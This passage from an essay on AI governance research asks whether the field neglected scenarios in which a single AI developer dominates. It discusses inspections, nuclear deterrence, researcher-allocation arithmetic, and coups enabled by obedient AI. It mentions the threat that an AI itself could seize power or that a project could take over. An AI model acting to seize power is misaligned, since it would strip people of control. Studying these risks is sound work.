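Their premise about speed is weaker than they suggest. They say that gradual improvement would let other states keep up, unless one state could develop superintelligence unimpeded. But a leader can also pull away without a sudden jump if it keeps its methods private or if its advantages reinforce each other, as Kokotajlo's argument and RAND's model of two economies both indicate. Katzke and Futerman's warning about domestic power would then still apply, even though the takeoff would be too gradual to alarm anyone into attacking.

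Researchers also disagree about whether inspections could work. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which they treat as a condition for successful arms control. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue nearly the opposite in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They say military and civilian AI are so alike and closely connected that inspectors would have to look into each country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes its members' military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware. Experience since then supports Vaynman and Volpe, because companies now use general models to speed up their own research and also sell those models, or close relatives of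 them, to the public.

In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will let any country escape nuclear retaliation, because its rivals can use decoys, move their weapons and keep their systems off networks. If he is right, a strategic monopoly is much less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Karl Mueller adds that governments may still attack if they believe a rival is about to gain such a monopoly. Kreps and colleagues mostly treat the United States and China as the competitors, and none of these arguments requires the companies within either country to be comparable.

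### Sound priorities or a gap

There is a good case that researchers were right to concentrate on scenarios with several developers. Treaties, safety standards and inspections take years to prepare, and work on them has to start while several companies are still willing to accept them. Many of the resulting measures, such as incident reports and outside testing, would also restrain a single leader. If takeoff lasted only days, governance could do little after it began, so researchers had more chance of being useful in the slower scenarios. The companies did stay close to one another, and if researchers had planned only for one winner since 2018, they would have had much less to offer California's legislature.

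The case that they left a gap doesn't require a single winner to be likely. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could take over at 30% or more, even in a slow takeoff. Suppose, as in the earlier example about Dafoe's portfolio, that n researchers working on the same subject do √n units of useful work. The best division then gives each subject a share of researchers proportional to the square of its probability times the value of a unit of work on it. With a 30% chance of a single winner and a 70% chance of several comparable developers, 100 researchers should divide like this:

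| Value of a unit of work on the single-winner case, compared with the other case | Researchers on the single-winner case |
|---|---|
| One third as much | 2 |
| The same | 16 |
| Three times as much | 62 |

People who agree about takeoff can therefore disagree about whether the field neglected the single-winner case. Someone who thinks outsiders could never influence a dominant project belongs in the top row, while someone who thinks a few early safeguards could prevent a permanent dictatorship belongs in the bottom row. Nobody has counted how many researchers work on each case, but if even 16 in 100 had been studying who would control a dominant project, the topic would probably take up more of Maas's catalogue.

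The shift toward several developers can't account for the whole gap. The coups that Davidson and colleagues describe could happen in a country with five equally strong AI companies, if one of them supplied the army. Many earlier writers on a single winner worried that the AI itself would take power, so they also paid limited attention to what a president or chief executive might do with an obedient system. The assumption of comparable developers did narrower damage by making it easy to treat competition between companies as a permanent check. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead recommend policies to preserve that competition, such as spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

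The gap is also easier to close early. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader can't unilaterally remove some safeguards, such as government oversight or contract terms that the software enforces. They want these in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, while customers can still switch suppliers.
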